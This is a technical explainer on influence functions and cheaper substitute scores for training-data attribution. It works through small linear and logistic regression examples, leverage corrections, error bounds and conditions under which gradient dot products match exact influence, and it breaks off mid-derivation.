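# Cheap substitutes for influence functions, tested in low-dimensional models

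## What influence functions measure and what the cheap scores leave out

An influence function estimates how a fitted model's error on one example would change if a particular example had been left out of the training data. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to find observations that distort an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) started its modern use in machine learning, which is to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. In one experiment, Koh and Liang took the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and deliberately removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital. They then fitted a model with 127 input features to predict which patients would return. Three of the four children left in the training data had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen. The fitted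 coefficients gave no clear hint of the cause. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

The formula requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. This is infeasible for a large neural network, so people often use a score that takes less computation and hope it picks out much the same training points. This is easiest to check in a model with few parameters, where we can compute both scores and compare them.

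### The formula

A model here is a function that maps inputs to predictions and has p adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line fitted to data has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training means choosing the parameters that minimize the total loss over n training points. The query point is the example whose loss or prediction someone wants to explain.

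Influence functions use two kinds of derivative. The gradient of an example is the vector of first derivatives of its loss with respect to the parameters, written g_i for training point i and g_q for the query. It points in the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises that example's loss fastest. The Hessian, H, is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* that the training data tightly constrain the parameters where the curvature is high, and that where it is near zero the parameters could change a lot with almost no increase in the loss.

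The derivation takes a few lines. At the minimum of the summed loss the training gradients add up to zero. Now give point i the weight 1 + ε instead of 1. The minimum moves to new parameters θ(ε), and there the weighted gradients again add up to zero:

(gradient of the summed loss at θ(ε)) + ε (gradient of point i's loss at θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term contributes H dθ/dε. The second contributes g_i, since everything else in it still carries a factor ε. Hence

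dθ/dε = −H^-1 g_i

and the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a movement of the query loss:

d(query loss)/dε = g_q^T dθ/dε = −g_q^T H^-1 g_i

To remove point i is to set ε to −1. If the straight-line approximation holds that far, the query loss changes by

g_q^T H^-1 g_i

which is the exact influence. "Exact" refers to the use of the full Hessian. The score is still an extrapolation from a tiny change of weight, and it can differ from the leave-one-out effect, the change that refitting without the point would produce. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the formula in the same way, while Koh and Liang reach it through a Taylor expansion. The argument assumes that training has really arrived at a minimum and that H has an inverse; Koh and Liang secure both by assuming a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest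 point. If training includes a penalty on large parameters, the second derivatives of the penalty belong in H as well.

Read from right to left, the formula first turns the training gradient into a shift of the parameters, H^-1 g_i, and then measures how much of that shift lies along the query's gradient. The inverse Hessian shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves sharply and stretches it where the loss is nearly flat. Moving in a sharply curved direction would raise the loss on many other training points, so removing one point shifts the parameters little in that direction.

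The idea of differentiating an estimate with respect to the data goes back to Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), in which he studied what he described as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also credits Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972), a method for estimating standard errors that uses the same kind of derivative.

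Papers use different signs and scales for influence scores, so a reader comparing them can easily confuse helpful and harmful points. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a point, so a helpful point has a negative score. They also average the loss over the n points instead of summing it, which divides the Hessian by n. Dividing their score by −n gives the expression above. Hong and colleagues use the positive sign with the averaged Hessian, so their scores are n times larger. The formula of Dawid and colleagues has an extra factor of 1/n, which makes it equal to the expression above. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) treats such conventions as differing by a global sign or scale. Changing the sign reverses a ranking, but changing the scale does not affect it. From here on, H is the Hessian of the summed loss, and a positive score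 marks a helpful point, one whose removal should raise the query loss.

### Linear regression, where the score comes apart

Linear regression shows what the formula is made of. The prediction for an input vector x is x^T θ, the residual r is the observed value minus the prediction, and the loss is half the squared residual. Differentiating gives g_i = −r_i x_i, and the Hessian is the sum of x_i x_i^T over the training points, which does not depend on the observed values at all. Put these into the formula, and the two minus signs cancel:

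exact influence = r_q × r_i × x_q^T H^-1 x_i

The score's three factors are the model's residual at the query, its residual at the training point, and how closely the two inputs are related after scaling by the spread of the training inputs. If all three are positive, the prediction at the query is too low and the training point pulls it upwards. Removing the point would lower the prediction further and raise the loss, so the point was helpful. *TICDA* (2026) obtains the same factorisation for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each example there has several outputs, so the product of residuals becomes a dot product of residual vectors.

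Replacing the query with the training point itself in the third factor gives x_i^T H^-1 x_i, the point's leverage, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly its own observed value determines the model's prediction for it. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, had already combined residual and leverage into one measure of how far the whole set of coefficients moves when a single observation is removed, without rerunning the regression for each observation. His introductory example shows why both are needed. A point with a residual of 1 (in units of its standard error) and a leverage of 0.9 has the same impact on the fit as a point with a residual of about 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25.

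Cook's analysis of a well-known set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables, shows the same pattern in real data. The year 1951 had the most impact on the coefficients, but 1956 had the largest standardised residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, so ranking the years by either factor alone would not have put 1951 first. Cook's measure concerns the coefficients as a whole rather than one query's loss, but any score that keeps some factors and drops the rest can miss the most influential point in the same way.

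### What each substitute drops

The gradient dot product, g_q^T g_i, leaves out H^-1. In linear regression it equals r_q r_i x_q^T x_i, which keeps both residuals but doesn't correct for the spread of the inputs. The dot product is proportional to how much the query loss falls after one small gradient descent step on training point i. It doesn't account for the other training points, whose gradients would oppose the parameter change in a full refit.

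The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. In linear regression, the length of g_i is the size of the residual times the length of x_i, so the score reduces to the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, multiplied by the signs of the two residuals. Because the sizes of the residuals cancel, a training point that the model fits almost perfectly can score as high as one that it misses badly.

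Nearest-neighbour scores leave out the residuals, including their signs. They use only the distance between two examples, measured on either the raw inputs or the model's internal features, typically the activations of a network's last hidden layer. The raw-input version uses neither the model nor the observed values. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested all of these scores on text classifiers in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, and they warn in a footnote that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence.

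Gradient similarity in this form comes from Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, first presented in 2019. Unlike the version in common use today, theirs uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss. They left out the loss because they were concerned about noisy labels. Once training has converged, the remaining loss gradient at the output points in random directions, because it reflects noise that the network could not fit. For linear regression the output gradient is just x_i, so their score has no residuals in it and is closer to a nearest-neighbour score than to influence. They also presented the missing inverse Hessian as a difference from influence functions, and did not claim to approximate them. Gradient similarity was treated as a stand-in for influence only later. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), for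 instance, list influence, gradient dot product and gradient cosine together in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, using loss gradients throughout. They compute the query's gradient with the model's predicted class instead of the true label, because they want to explain the prediction and not the error.

A constructed example makes the omissions concrete. Take a linear regression with two inputs whose Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100 and 4. The training data vary a great deal along the first input, which fixes the first coefficient firmly, and much less along the second. The query has input (1, 1) and residual 1. Three of the training points are:

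| Training point | Input | Residual | Exact influence | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.030 | 3.0 | 0.71 | 2.24 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Exact influence ranks B first by a wide margin. The dot product ranks A first because A has the longest gradient and the dot product does not discount the well-determined direction in which that gradient lies. The cosine gives A and B the same score. Both the cosine and the distance rank C first, although the model already fits C so well that removing it would change little. The numbers were chosen to make the scores disagree. If the two entries in the Hessian were equal, the dot product would rank the points exactly as influence does.

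Comparisons on real data usually summarize such a table with a correlation. The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it equals 1 when one list is an increasing linear function of the other. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the examples have the same order in both lists. The two correlations can have opposite signs. For the three points above, exact influence and the gradient dot product have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of about −0.2.

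Koh and Liang did the same kind of analysis on a real task. They fitted logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes, to images of handwritten ones and sevens. Its influence score has much the same factors as in linear regression, but the probability that the model gives to the wrong label replaces the residual. When they dropped that term for the training point, many points with almost no influence appeared to have a lot. When they dropped H^-1 instead, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the labels alone decide the sign. With H^-1 included, many training sevens harmed the prediction for a seven.

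### What the scores cost

Forming H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes another p³. The gradient dot product and the cosine require one gradient per training point, or about np operations, and a nearest-neighbour score requires one distance per point. For large p the gap is enormous. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that the full matrix H for BERT, a language model with over a hundred million parameters, would take up about 12 petabytes.

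Koh and Liang avoid storing the Hessian by computing H^-1 g_q with iterative methods that only multiply the Hessian by a vector, and they reuse the result for every training point. This is still slow in a big network. On a 2015 graphics card, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per query for the top five layers of BERT, against less than 0.01 seconds for influence restricted to the last linear layer and less than 0.0001 seconds for a similarity score. They put the total time for all 1,821 test sentences of one dataset at about six days for the five layers and 0.2 seconds for similarity. Hong and colleagues describe another approach, which replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation that is easy to invert. Researchers have used this approach to apply influence functions to language models of about 50 billion parameters. Other methods leave out the curvature. *Follow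 the Gradient* (2026), which traces unsafe behaviour in language models to training documents, names TracIn (2020) as one of these. The paper's own method scores documents by how closely their compressed gradients align with those of a target set.

In a small model, the Hessian is easy to compute and invert. With 20 parameters and 10,000 training points, forming it takes about four million multiplications and inverting it takes a few thousand more, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Dawid and colleagues worked with a network of around a thousand parameters and used a single Hessian computation for influence and three other diagnostics. The inverse needs to be computed only once per model. After that, each new query takes one multiplication by the p-by-p inverse, plus one dot product per training point, which the gradient dot product score also requires.

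Nobody with a 20-parameter regression has a practical reason to use a substitute for influence functions. People test substitutes on models this small to find out whether to trust them, because the right answer is available for comparison. That answer is usually unavailable for models with billions of parameters, where people rely on the substitutes.

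## Computing the exact reference in a small model

When a model has few parameters, we can compare a substitute score with either exact influence, which requires one fit and one matrix inverse, or the leave-one-out effect, which requires a new fit for every point removed. Exact influence is the right reference for measuring the error a substitute introduces by leaving out parts of the formula. But people who ask which training points are responsible for a prediction usually want to know how it would change without each of those points, which is what the leave-one-out effect measures. The two references can disagree badly, even in a linear regression with four data points.

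### Four points worked by hand

The model is a linear regression with two inputs, no intercept and half the squared residual as the loss. The training inputs are A = (3, 1), B = (3, −1), C = (−3, 1) and D = (−3, −1), with observed values 7, 3, −1 and −1.

The Hessian is the sum of x_i x_i^T. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 36, the squares of the second coordinates add up to 4, and the cross-products cancel, so H is diagonal with entries 36 and 4. The best coefficients solve Hθ = Σ x_i y_i. The right-hand side is (36, 4), which gives θ = (1, 1). The model then predicts 4, 2, −2 and −4 for the four points and leaves residuals of 3, 1, 1 and 3.

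The query has input (1, 2) and observed value 4. The model predicts 3, so the residual is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Every training point's influence is computed from the same vector, x_q^T H^-1 = (1/36, 1/2). Its dot product with A's input is 0.583, and multiplying that by the query's residual of 1 and A's residual of 3 gives an exact influence of 1.75 for A.

For the leave-one-out effect of A, fit the regression to B, C and D alone. The coefficients become (0.5, −0.5), the prediction for the query drops to −0.5, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 10.125. The same two calculations for the other points give:

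| Point removed | Residual | Exact influence | Coefficients after refitting | Query prediction after refitting | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 9.63 |
| B | 1 | −0.42 | (0.83, 1.5) | 3.83 | −0.49 |
| C | 1 | 0.42 | (1.17, 0.5) | 2.17 | 1.18 |
| D | 3 | −1.75 | (1.5, 2.5) | 6.5 | 2.63 |

Influence correctly ranks A first but understates its effect by a factor of 5.5. It also ranks D as the most harmful of the four points, although removing D raises the query loss more than removing B or C does. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.4.

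### The leverage correction

Part of the gap has a closed form. At the old parameters, the gradient of the remaining training loss is −g_i, because all the gradients together add up to zero. The Hessian of the remaining loss is H − H_i, where H_i holds the second derivatives of point i's own loss. Newton's method approximates a function by a quadratic with the same gradient and curvature, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. One such step, starting from the old parameters, changes them by

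(H − H_i)^-1 g_i

whereas influence predicts a change of H^-1 g_i. Influence therefore keeps the curvature that point i contributed, even though the point is gone. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, point out that for a quadratic loss the single Newton step lands exactly on the refitted model, since the approximation is then the function itself.

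In linear regression H_i is x_i x_i^T. The Sherman–Morrison formula, an identity for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, gives

(H − x_i x_i^T)^-1 x_i = H^-1 x_i / (1 − h_i)

where h_i = x_i^T H^-1 x_i is the leverage of the point. Refitting therefore moves the parameters in exactly the direction that influence predicts, but 1/(1 − h_i) times as far. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) cites the result as well known and notes that it carries over to ridge regression. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a chapter to leave-one-out formulas of this type, partly because they make computation fast: nobody has to run the n separate regressions.

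All four points in the example have a leverage of 9/36 + 1/4 = 0.5, so removing any one of them moves the coefficients twice as far as influence predicts. The factor would be 1.11 at a leverage of 0.1 and 10 at 0.9. Unequal leverages can therefore change the ranking of the points as well as the size of their scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows a linear regression in which influence ranks one point highest, but removing another, which has the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. The paper uses this case to dispute a common view that influence is an accurate replacement for refitting in linear models.

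### Why D gets the wrong sign

The leverage correction doubles D's score but leaves it negative, so it cannot fix the wrong sign by itself. Write s for the change in the query's prediction when a point is removed. The new residual is r_q − s, and the loss changes by

−r_q s + s²/2

Influence keeps only the term −r_q s and drops the squared term. The s it uses is also the true value multiplied by 1 − h_i. For D, the true s is 3.5, so the two terms are −3.5 and 6.125, which add up to the 2.63 in the table. Influence uses s = 1.75 and gives −1.75.

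The model's prediction of 3 was too low, and D was pulling it down. Raising the prediction reduces the error until it reaches the observed value of 4, but removing D raises it to 6.5, where the error is larger than before. The influence estimate misses this overshoot because it extrapolates linearly from the slope of the query loss at the old prediction. Omitting either the squared term or the leverage correction is enough to produce the wrong sign. The estimate for D is −0.22 if we omit only the leverage correction and −3.5 if we omit only the squared term.

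*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) also splits the gap between influence and the Newton step into a part from the change in the Hessian and a part from the curvature of the quantity being explained. For a convex query loss, the main curvature term is never negative, so it adds to the effect of removing a helpful point and counteracts the effect of removing a harmful one. Influence therefore tends to understate the effect of removing helpful points but has no consistent bias for harmful ones.

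A simple way to avoid the curvature term is to explain the query's prediction instead of its loss, because the prediction is linear in the parameters. In the example, removing A, B, C and D changes the prediction by −3.5, 0.83, −0.83 and 3.5. These are exactly twice the changes that influence predicts, so the two rankings match.

### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, let y_i be 0 or 1 and let p_i be the probability that the model gives to label 1 (p without a subscript is still the number of parameters). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed label. With a ridge term, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of θ, the two ingredients are

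g_i = (p_i − y_i) x_i

H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_i^T + λI

Each point now has a weight of p_i(1 − p_i) in the Hessian. The weight is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p_i is 0.01 or 0.99, so points with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 contribute little curvature. The ridge term adds λ to every eigenvalue, which guarantees that H is invertible.

The fit has no closed form, so a program repeats Newton steps until the gradient of the total loss, including the penalty, is close to zero. It then evaluates H at those parameters and inverts it. The exact influence is (p_q − y_q)(p_i − y_i) x_q^T H^-1 x_i.

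The leverage correction carries over to logistic regression if the leverage includes the weight p_i(1 − p_i): h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_i^T H^-1 x_i. *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions* (2020) derives this with the Sherman–Morrison formula for models with a ridge term, which stays in place when a training point is deleted. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) traces the one-step formula for logistic regression to Pregibon (1981) and bases its method for neural networks on it. *TRAK* applies the formula to the raw output x_q^T θ rather than the probability, so the curvature of the query loss does not affect the result.

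The Newton step is exact in linear regression but only approximate here, because the weights p_i(1 − p_i) change with the parameters. For example, suppose an intercept-only model with no ridge term is fitted to eight observations with label 1 and two with label 0. The fitted probability is 0.8 and the parameter is log 4 = 1.386. Every point has a weight of 0.16, so H = 1.6 and each leverage is 0.1. Deleting an observation with label 0 changes the fitted probability to 8/9 and raises the parameter by 0.693. The influence estimate of this rise is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, and the Newton estimate is 0.8/1.44 = 0.556. Deleting an observation with label 1 instead lowers the parameter by 0.134, compared with estimates of 0.125 and 0.139. The Newton step is closer in both cases, but for the rarer label it recovers less than a third of what influence misses. In a model this small, it is easy to repeat the step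 until it converges to the true leave-one-out effect.

### When the two references agree

The leverages in a linear regression without a ridge term add up to p, so their average is p/n. The four-point example has high leverages because it has two parameters and only four points. With 20 parameters and 10,000 points, the average is 0.002, and at that leverage refitting moves the parameters about 0.2% further than influence predicts. A ridge term also lowers the leverages. In the four-point example, λ = 4 would change the diagonal entries of H to 40 and 8 and reduce each leverage to 0.35.

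Low leverage also tames the squared term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift s in the query's prediction is at most

|r_i| √(h_q h_i) / (1 − h_i)

where h_q = x_q^T H^-1 x_q is the query's counterpart of leverage. If s is small, s² is much smaller.

We can see both effects by replacing each of the four training points with 100 copies. The fit stays the same, the Hessian is 100 times larger, and every leverage falls to 0.005. Removing one copy of A now raises the query loss by 0.0177, and influence predicts 0.0175. For a copy of D, the true change is −0.0174 and the prediction is −0.0175. The references agree to within 2%, and the prediction for D has the right sign.

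Low leverage doesn't guarantee that influence has the right sign. The sign depends on how s compares with the query's own residual, because the loss rises whenever the prediction overshoots the target by more than the original error. If the query's observed value were 3.005 instead of 4, removing one copy of D would shift the prediction by 0.018, far past the target, and influence would again have the wrong sign. Queries that the model already fits almost perfectly therefore need care.

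Koh and Liang's retraining check is the best-known case of close agreement between influence estimates and actual retraining. They fitted ten-class logistic regression to 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, positive or negative, and refitted the model without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and the same held for other test images. An estimate of the inverse Hessian that took less computation, based on random samples of the training images, was also accurate. Even a single run of 5,000 samples, although noisier, was enough to identify the most influential images.

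The setting was favourable. The model had 7,840 weights (784 pixels times ten classes) for 55,000 images, so the average leverage, summed over the ten outputs, was below 0.15. A misclassified query also has a large loss gradient, which makes an overshoot less likely. When refitting, Koh and Liang left out only images that influence had already ranked highly, so the check could not reveal an influential image that the formula had missed. I think the check is good evidence that high scores were accurate in that model, but weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking.

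### Error bounds for convex models

Several papers prove bounds on the distance between the estimates and the refitted model when the loss is convex. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives finite-sample bounds for influence that also cover groups of points. Koh and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the approximation becomes exact as the removed fraction of the data goes to zero.

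Koh and colleagues' own bound is for the Newton step. If k points are removed, its error is at most

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³

Here C_ℓ is the length of the longest training gradient, C_H bounds how fast the Hessian of a single example changes with the parameters, C_f bounds the slope of the quantity being explained, and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the ridge term. For squared loss, C_H is zero, so the Newton step has no error. The error of influence is at most the Newton step's error plus the gap between the two methods. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) shows that, under similar conditions, they give nearly the same estimate of the average leave-one-out loss, although influence requires one Hessian inversion and the Newton method requires n.

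These guarantees require strong assumptions. The proof of Koh and colleagues' bound assumes a minimum curvature at all parameter values, not just the fitted ones. *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020) describes other early bounds that require bounded data and parameters, or hard-to-check regularity conditions on every leave-one-out problem. Logistic regression without a ridge term fails the curvature condition. As the parameters grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the weights p_i(1 − p_i) and the curvature approach 0. A ridge term restores a minimum of λ, but Rubinstein and Hopkins observe that the λ people use in practice is small and enters the bound as 1/λ³. With the usual choice of λ, the error bound grows with the size of the dataset, while the actual error shrinks.

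Their own theorem requires conditions only near the Newton estimate. The remaining loss must have a minimum curvature within some radius of that estimate, and its Hessian must not change much along the step. If the product of the two constants that measure these conditions is smaller than the radius, that product bounds the error. The constants and the bound can be computed without refitting because the Newton estimate is already known.

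For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins also worked out how the errors scale, up to logarithmic factors and with p and k much smaller than √n. When one random point is removed, the error in the parameters is of order p/n² for the Newton step and p^(3/2)/n² for influence. The parameter change itself is of order √p/n, so the relative error of influence is of order p/n, the same as the average leverage. The simple rule from linear regression therefore also holds here, at least in this idealized model.

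### Removing groups

Influence is additive, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. True removal effects need not be additive, and in the four-point data some are not. Removing A and C together raises the query loss by 13.72, but their separate effects add up to 10.81. For A and B, the joint effect is 6.22 and the sum is 9.14. In both pairs the changes in the coefficients add up exactly, but the query loss depends on the square of the total shift, so shifts in the same direction reinforce each other and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

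Removing A and D leaves only the inputs B = (3, −1) and C = (−3, 1), which lie on one line through the origin. They cannot determine two coefficients, so without a ridge term there is no unique refitted model. The influence score for this removal is 1.75 − 1.75 = 0.

Adding up the effects of removing single copies of a duplicated point can also give the wrong sign for the effect of removing them all. In the version of the data with 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of D lowers the query loss by 0.0174, and a hundred such effects add up to −1.74. But removing all hundred copies leaves the same regression as removing D from the original four points, and the loss rises by 2.63. Each copy is nearly redundant while the others remain. For k identical copies of a point, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton step changes a prediction by 1/(1 − k h_i) times as much as influence does, which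 here is 1/(1 − 100 × 0.005) = 2.

Given all this, the predicted effects in their experiments correlated surprisingly well with the actual ones. They fitted logistic regression with a ridge term to five datasets and removed around 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they built many of the groups from similar points or from points that all had high influence on the same query. The Spearman correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted effects were often much too small. For naturally occurring groups, each made up of one crowdworker's examples in a language dataset of about 390,000 sentence pairs, the correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence on test performance.

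Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was so high, and they constructed data in which it breaks down. In one case they drew 120 points in 60 dimensions, then searched for pairs of points, and then for a query, that would make influence and the Newton step disagree, and found pairs for which the two had opposite signs. Because they searched for failures deliberately, we can't infer from this how common failures are in real data.

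*Rescaled Influence Functions* offers a partial repair that takes little compute, applying the leverage correction to each point separately and adding up the results. In logistic regressions on image, text and audio data, the corrected sums closely matched the true effects, while plain influence usually underestimated them. The two methods gave similar answers when there were many more training points than parameters or the ridge term was strong. Rubinstein and Hopkins later added a factor of n/(n − k) to account for the data lost in a random removal. Neither correction handles duplicates. For the hundred copies of D, the corrected sum gives an increase of 1.76 in the query's prediction and the extra factor brings this to 2.35, but refitting raises the prediction by 3.5.

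## The gradient dot product: leaving out the curvature

The gradient dot product, which replaces H^-1 with the identity matrix, is still used on large models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compare it with two methods that approximate the Hessian, using language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Their version of the dot product compresses the gradients and scales them to unit length. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) defend the dot product as a method in its own right. They concede that it may miss the exact size of an influence, but argue that it reliably shows the sign, which tells us whether a training point helps or harms. We can work out when that is true for a model with a known Hessian.

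### Both scores in the Hessian's eigenvectors

An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning. The stretching factor is its eigenvalue, λ, and it equals the curvature of the summed loss in that direction. Because H is symmetric, it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Let a_j be the component of the query's gradient along the j-th eigenvector, and b_j the component of the training gradient. Then

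gradient dot product = Σ a_j b_j

exact influence = Σ a_j b_j / λ_j

The gradient dot product adds up p products with equal weight. Influence adds up the same products after dividing each one by the curvature in its direction.

Leaving out the curvature matters because the largest products tend to come from the directions that influence scales down most. In linear regression, the curvature is high in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and the gradient −r_i x_i tends to have large components in the same directions. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, a_j and b_j are typically each ten times larger there, so their product is 100 times larger. Dividing by λ_j cancels this difference. Typically, then, all directions contribute equally to the exact influence, while the few directions in which the inputs vary most dominate the dot product.

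If H is a multiple of the identity, cI, influence is the dot product divided by c, so the two scores agree perfectly. In a linear regression this means uncorrelated features with equal spread. For a single query, it is enough that the query's gradient lies entirely in directions with the same curvature λ, which makes it an eigenvector of H. The products in all other directions are then zero, whatever the training gradient, so influence is the dot product divided by λ. The dot product therefore ranks training points correctly for that query, however uneven the curvature is elsewhere. If the curvatures in the query's directions are only nearly equal, the scores are nearly proportional, except where positive and negative products almost cancel.

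However, the factor 1/λ differs from query to query. Dot products understate the influences for a query in a flat direction, so scores aren't comparable between queries, even when the dot product ranks the training points correctly for each one.

### When the signs must match

The condition number k is the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest. It sets a limit on how far the two scores can disagree, and the derivation needs only a little algebra. Scale both gradients to length 1, which changes neither sign, and call them u and w. Their dot product is now the gradient cosine, c. For any symmetric matrix,

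u^T H^-1 w = ¼ (u + w)^T H^-1 (u + w) − ¼ (u − w)^T H^-1 (u − w)

The first term is smallest if u + w lies in the most sharply curved direction, and the second is largest if u − w lies in the flattest. The squared lengths of u + w and u − w are 2 + 2c and 2 − 2c, so

u^T H^-1 w ≥ (1 + c) / (2λ_max) − (1 − c) / (2λ_min)

The right-hand side is positive when (1 + c)/(1 − c) is greater than k, which rearranges to

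c > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

If the cosine is negative, the same argument applies with −w in place of w. So the dot product and exact influence have the same sign whenever the absolute value of the gradient cosine exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1).

This is a case of a known result about how much a matrix can change the angle between two vectors. Wielandt proved it for vectors at right angles, and Bauer and Householder extended it to other angles. *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces* (Lin and Sinnamon, 2012) restates it for any two ways of measuring angles in the same space, which here are the ordinary one and the one based on H^-1. The paper also identifies all the cases of equality, which show that no lower threshold would work. If u + w points along the sharpest eigenvector and u − w along the flattest, the influence is zero at the threshold and has the opposite sign just below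 it.

If a linear regression has two standardised features (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation r, its Hessian has n on the diagonal and nr off it. The eigenvalues are n(1 + r) and n(1 − r), so k = (1 + |r|)/(1 − |r|), and the threshold (k − 1)/(k + 1) simplifies to |r|. Adding an intercept doesn't change k, because its eigenvalue, n, lies between the other two. The sign is therefore certain to be right only if the gradient cosine is larger in absolute value than the correlation between the features.

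| Condition number k | Absolute cosine required (also the correlation of two standardised features with this k) | Largest angle allowed between the gradients | Ratio of standard deviations that gives this k if the features are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 60° | 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 37° | 3 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 26° | 4.4 |
| 1000 | 0.998 | 3.6° | 32 |

The last column shows how quickly the guarantee disappears. In a regression on people's age in years and income in thousands of dollars, one feature can easily vary three times as much as the other, which is enough to require a cosine of 0.8. Such cosines become rare with more parameters. Two random directions in 20 dimensions have an absolute cosine above 0.5 only about 2% of the time, so if gradients pointed in random directions, the guarantee would cover few pairs even at k = 3.

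The signs can match even when a match isn't guaranteed. Disagreement becomes possible at the threshold, and how often it happens depends on the data.

### The four-point regression

The regression worked by hand earlier has the training inputs A = (3, 1), B = (3, −1), C = (−3, 1) and D = (−3, −1), residuals of 3, 1, 1 and 3, and a query at (1, 2) with a residual of 1. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 36 and 4, so the eigenvectors are the two input axes and k = 9. The threshold is 0.8.

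| Point | Product along the first axis | Product along the second axis | Gradient dot product | Exact influence | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| B | 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| C | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| D | −9 | −6 | −15 | −1.75 | −0.71 |

The dot product has the wrong sign for B and C. For B, the first axis contributes 3 and the second −2, so the dot product is slightly positive. Influence divides the 3 by 36 and the −2 by 4, so the second term far outweighs the first and the sum is negative. The absolute cosines of B and C are 0.14, far below the threshold. A and D are also below it, and their signs are right only because the products for the two axes have the same sign, so weighting them can't change the sign of the sum.

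The dot product does worse when checked against refitting without each point. It predicts the direction of the true change in the query loss only for A, whereas influence predicts it correctly for every point except D.

Still, the two columns of scores look very similar by the usual measures, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The two large scores dominate the Pearson correlation, and the Spearman correlation is below 1 only because B and C swap ranks.

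### How strongly the scores correlate

We can also calculate what correlation to expect, given one assumption: that the sum of g_i g_i^T over the training points is proportional to H. In linear regression this holds if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs. In logistic regression it holds approximately if the model's predicted probabilities are correct. The training gradients add up to zero at the minimum (without a ridge term), so for any query both lists of scores have a mean of zero. The Pearson correlation between them across the training points works out as

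|g_q|² / √( (g_q^T H g_q)(g_q^T H^-1 g_q) )

This is 1 if the query's gradient is an eigenvector. By Kantorovich's inequality, its minimum is 2√k/(k + 1), which occurs when the gradient is split equally between the sharpest and flattest directions. The minimum is 0.87 for k = 3, 0.60 for k = 9, 0.44 for k = 19 and 0.06 for k = 1000. The substitute can therefore look good on one query and bad on another in the same model.

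If the queries come from the same distribution as the training data, the correlation over all pairs of queries and training points is

Σ λ_j / √( p Σ λ_j² )

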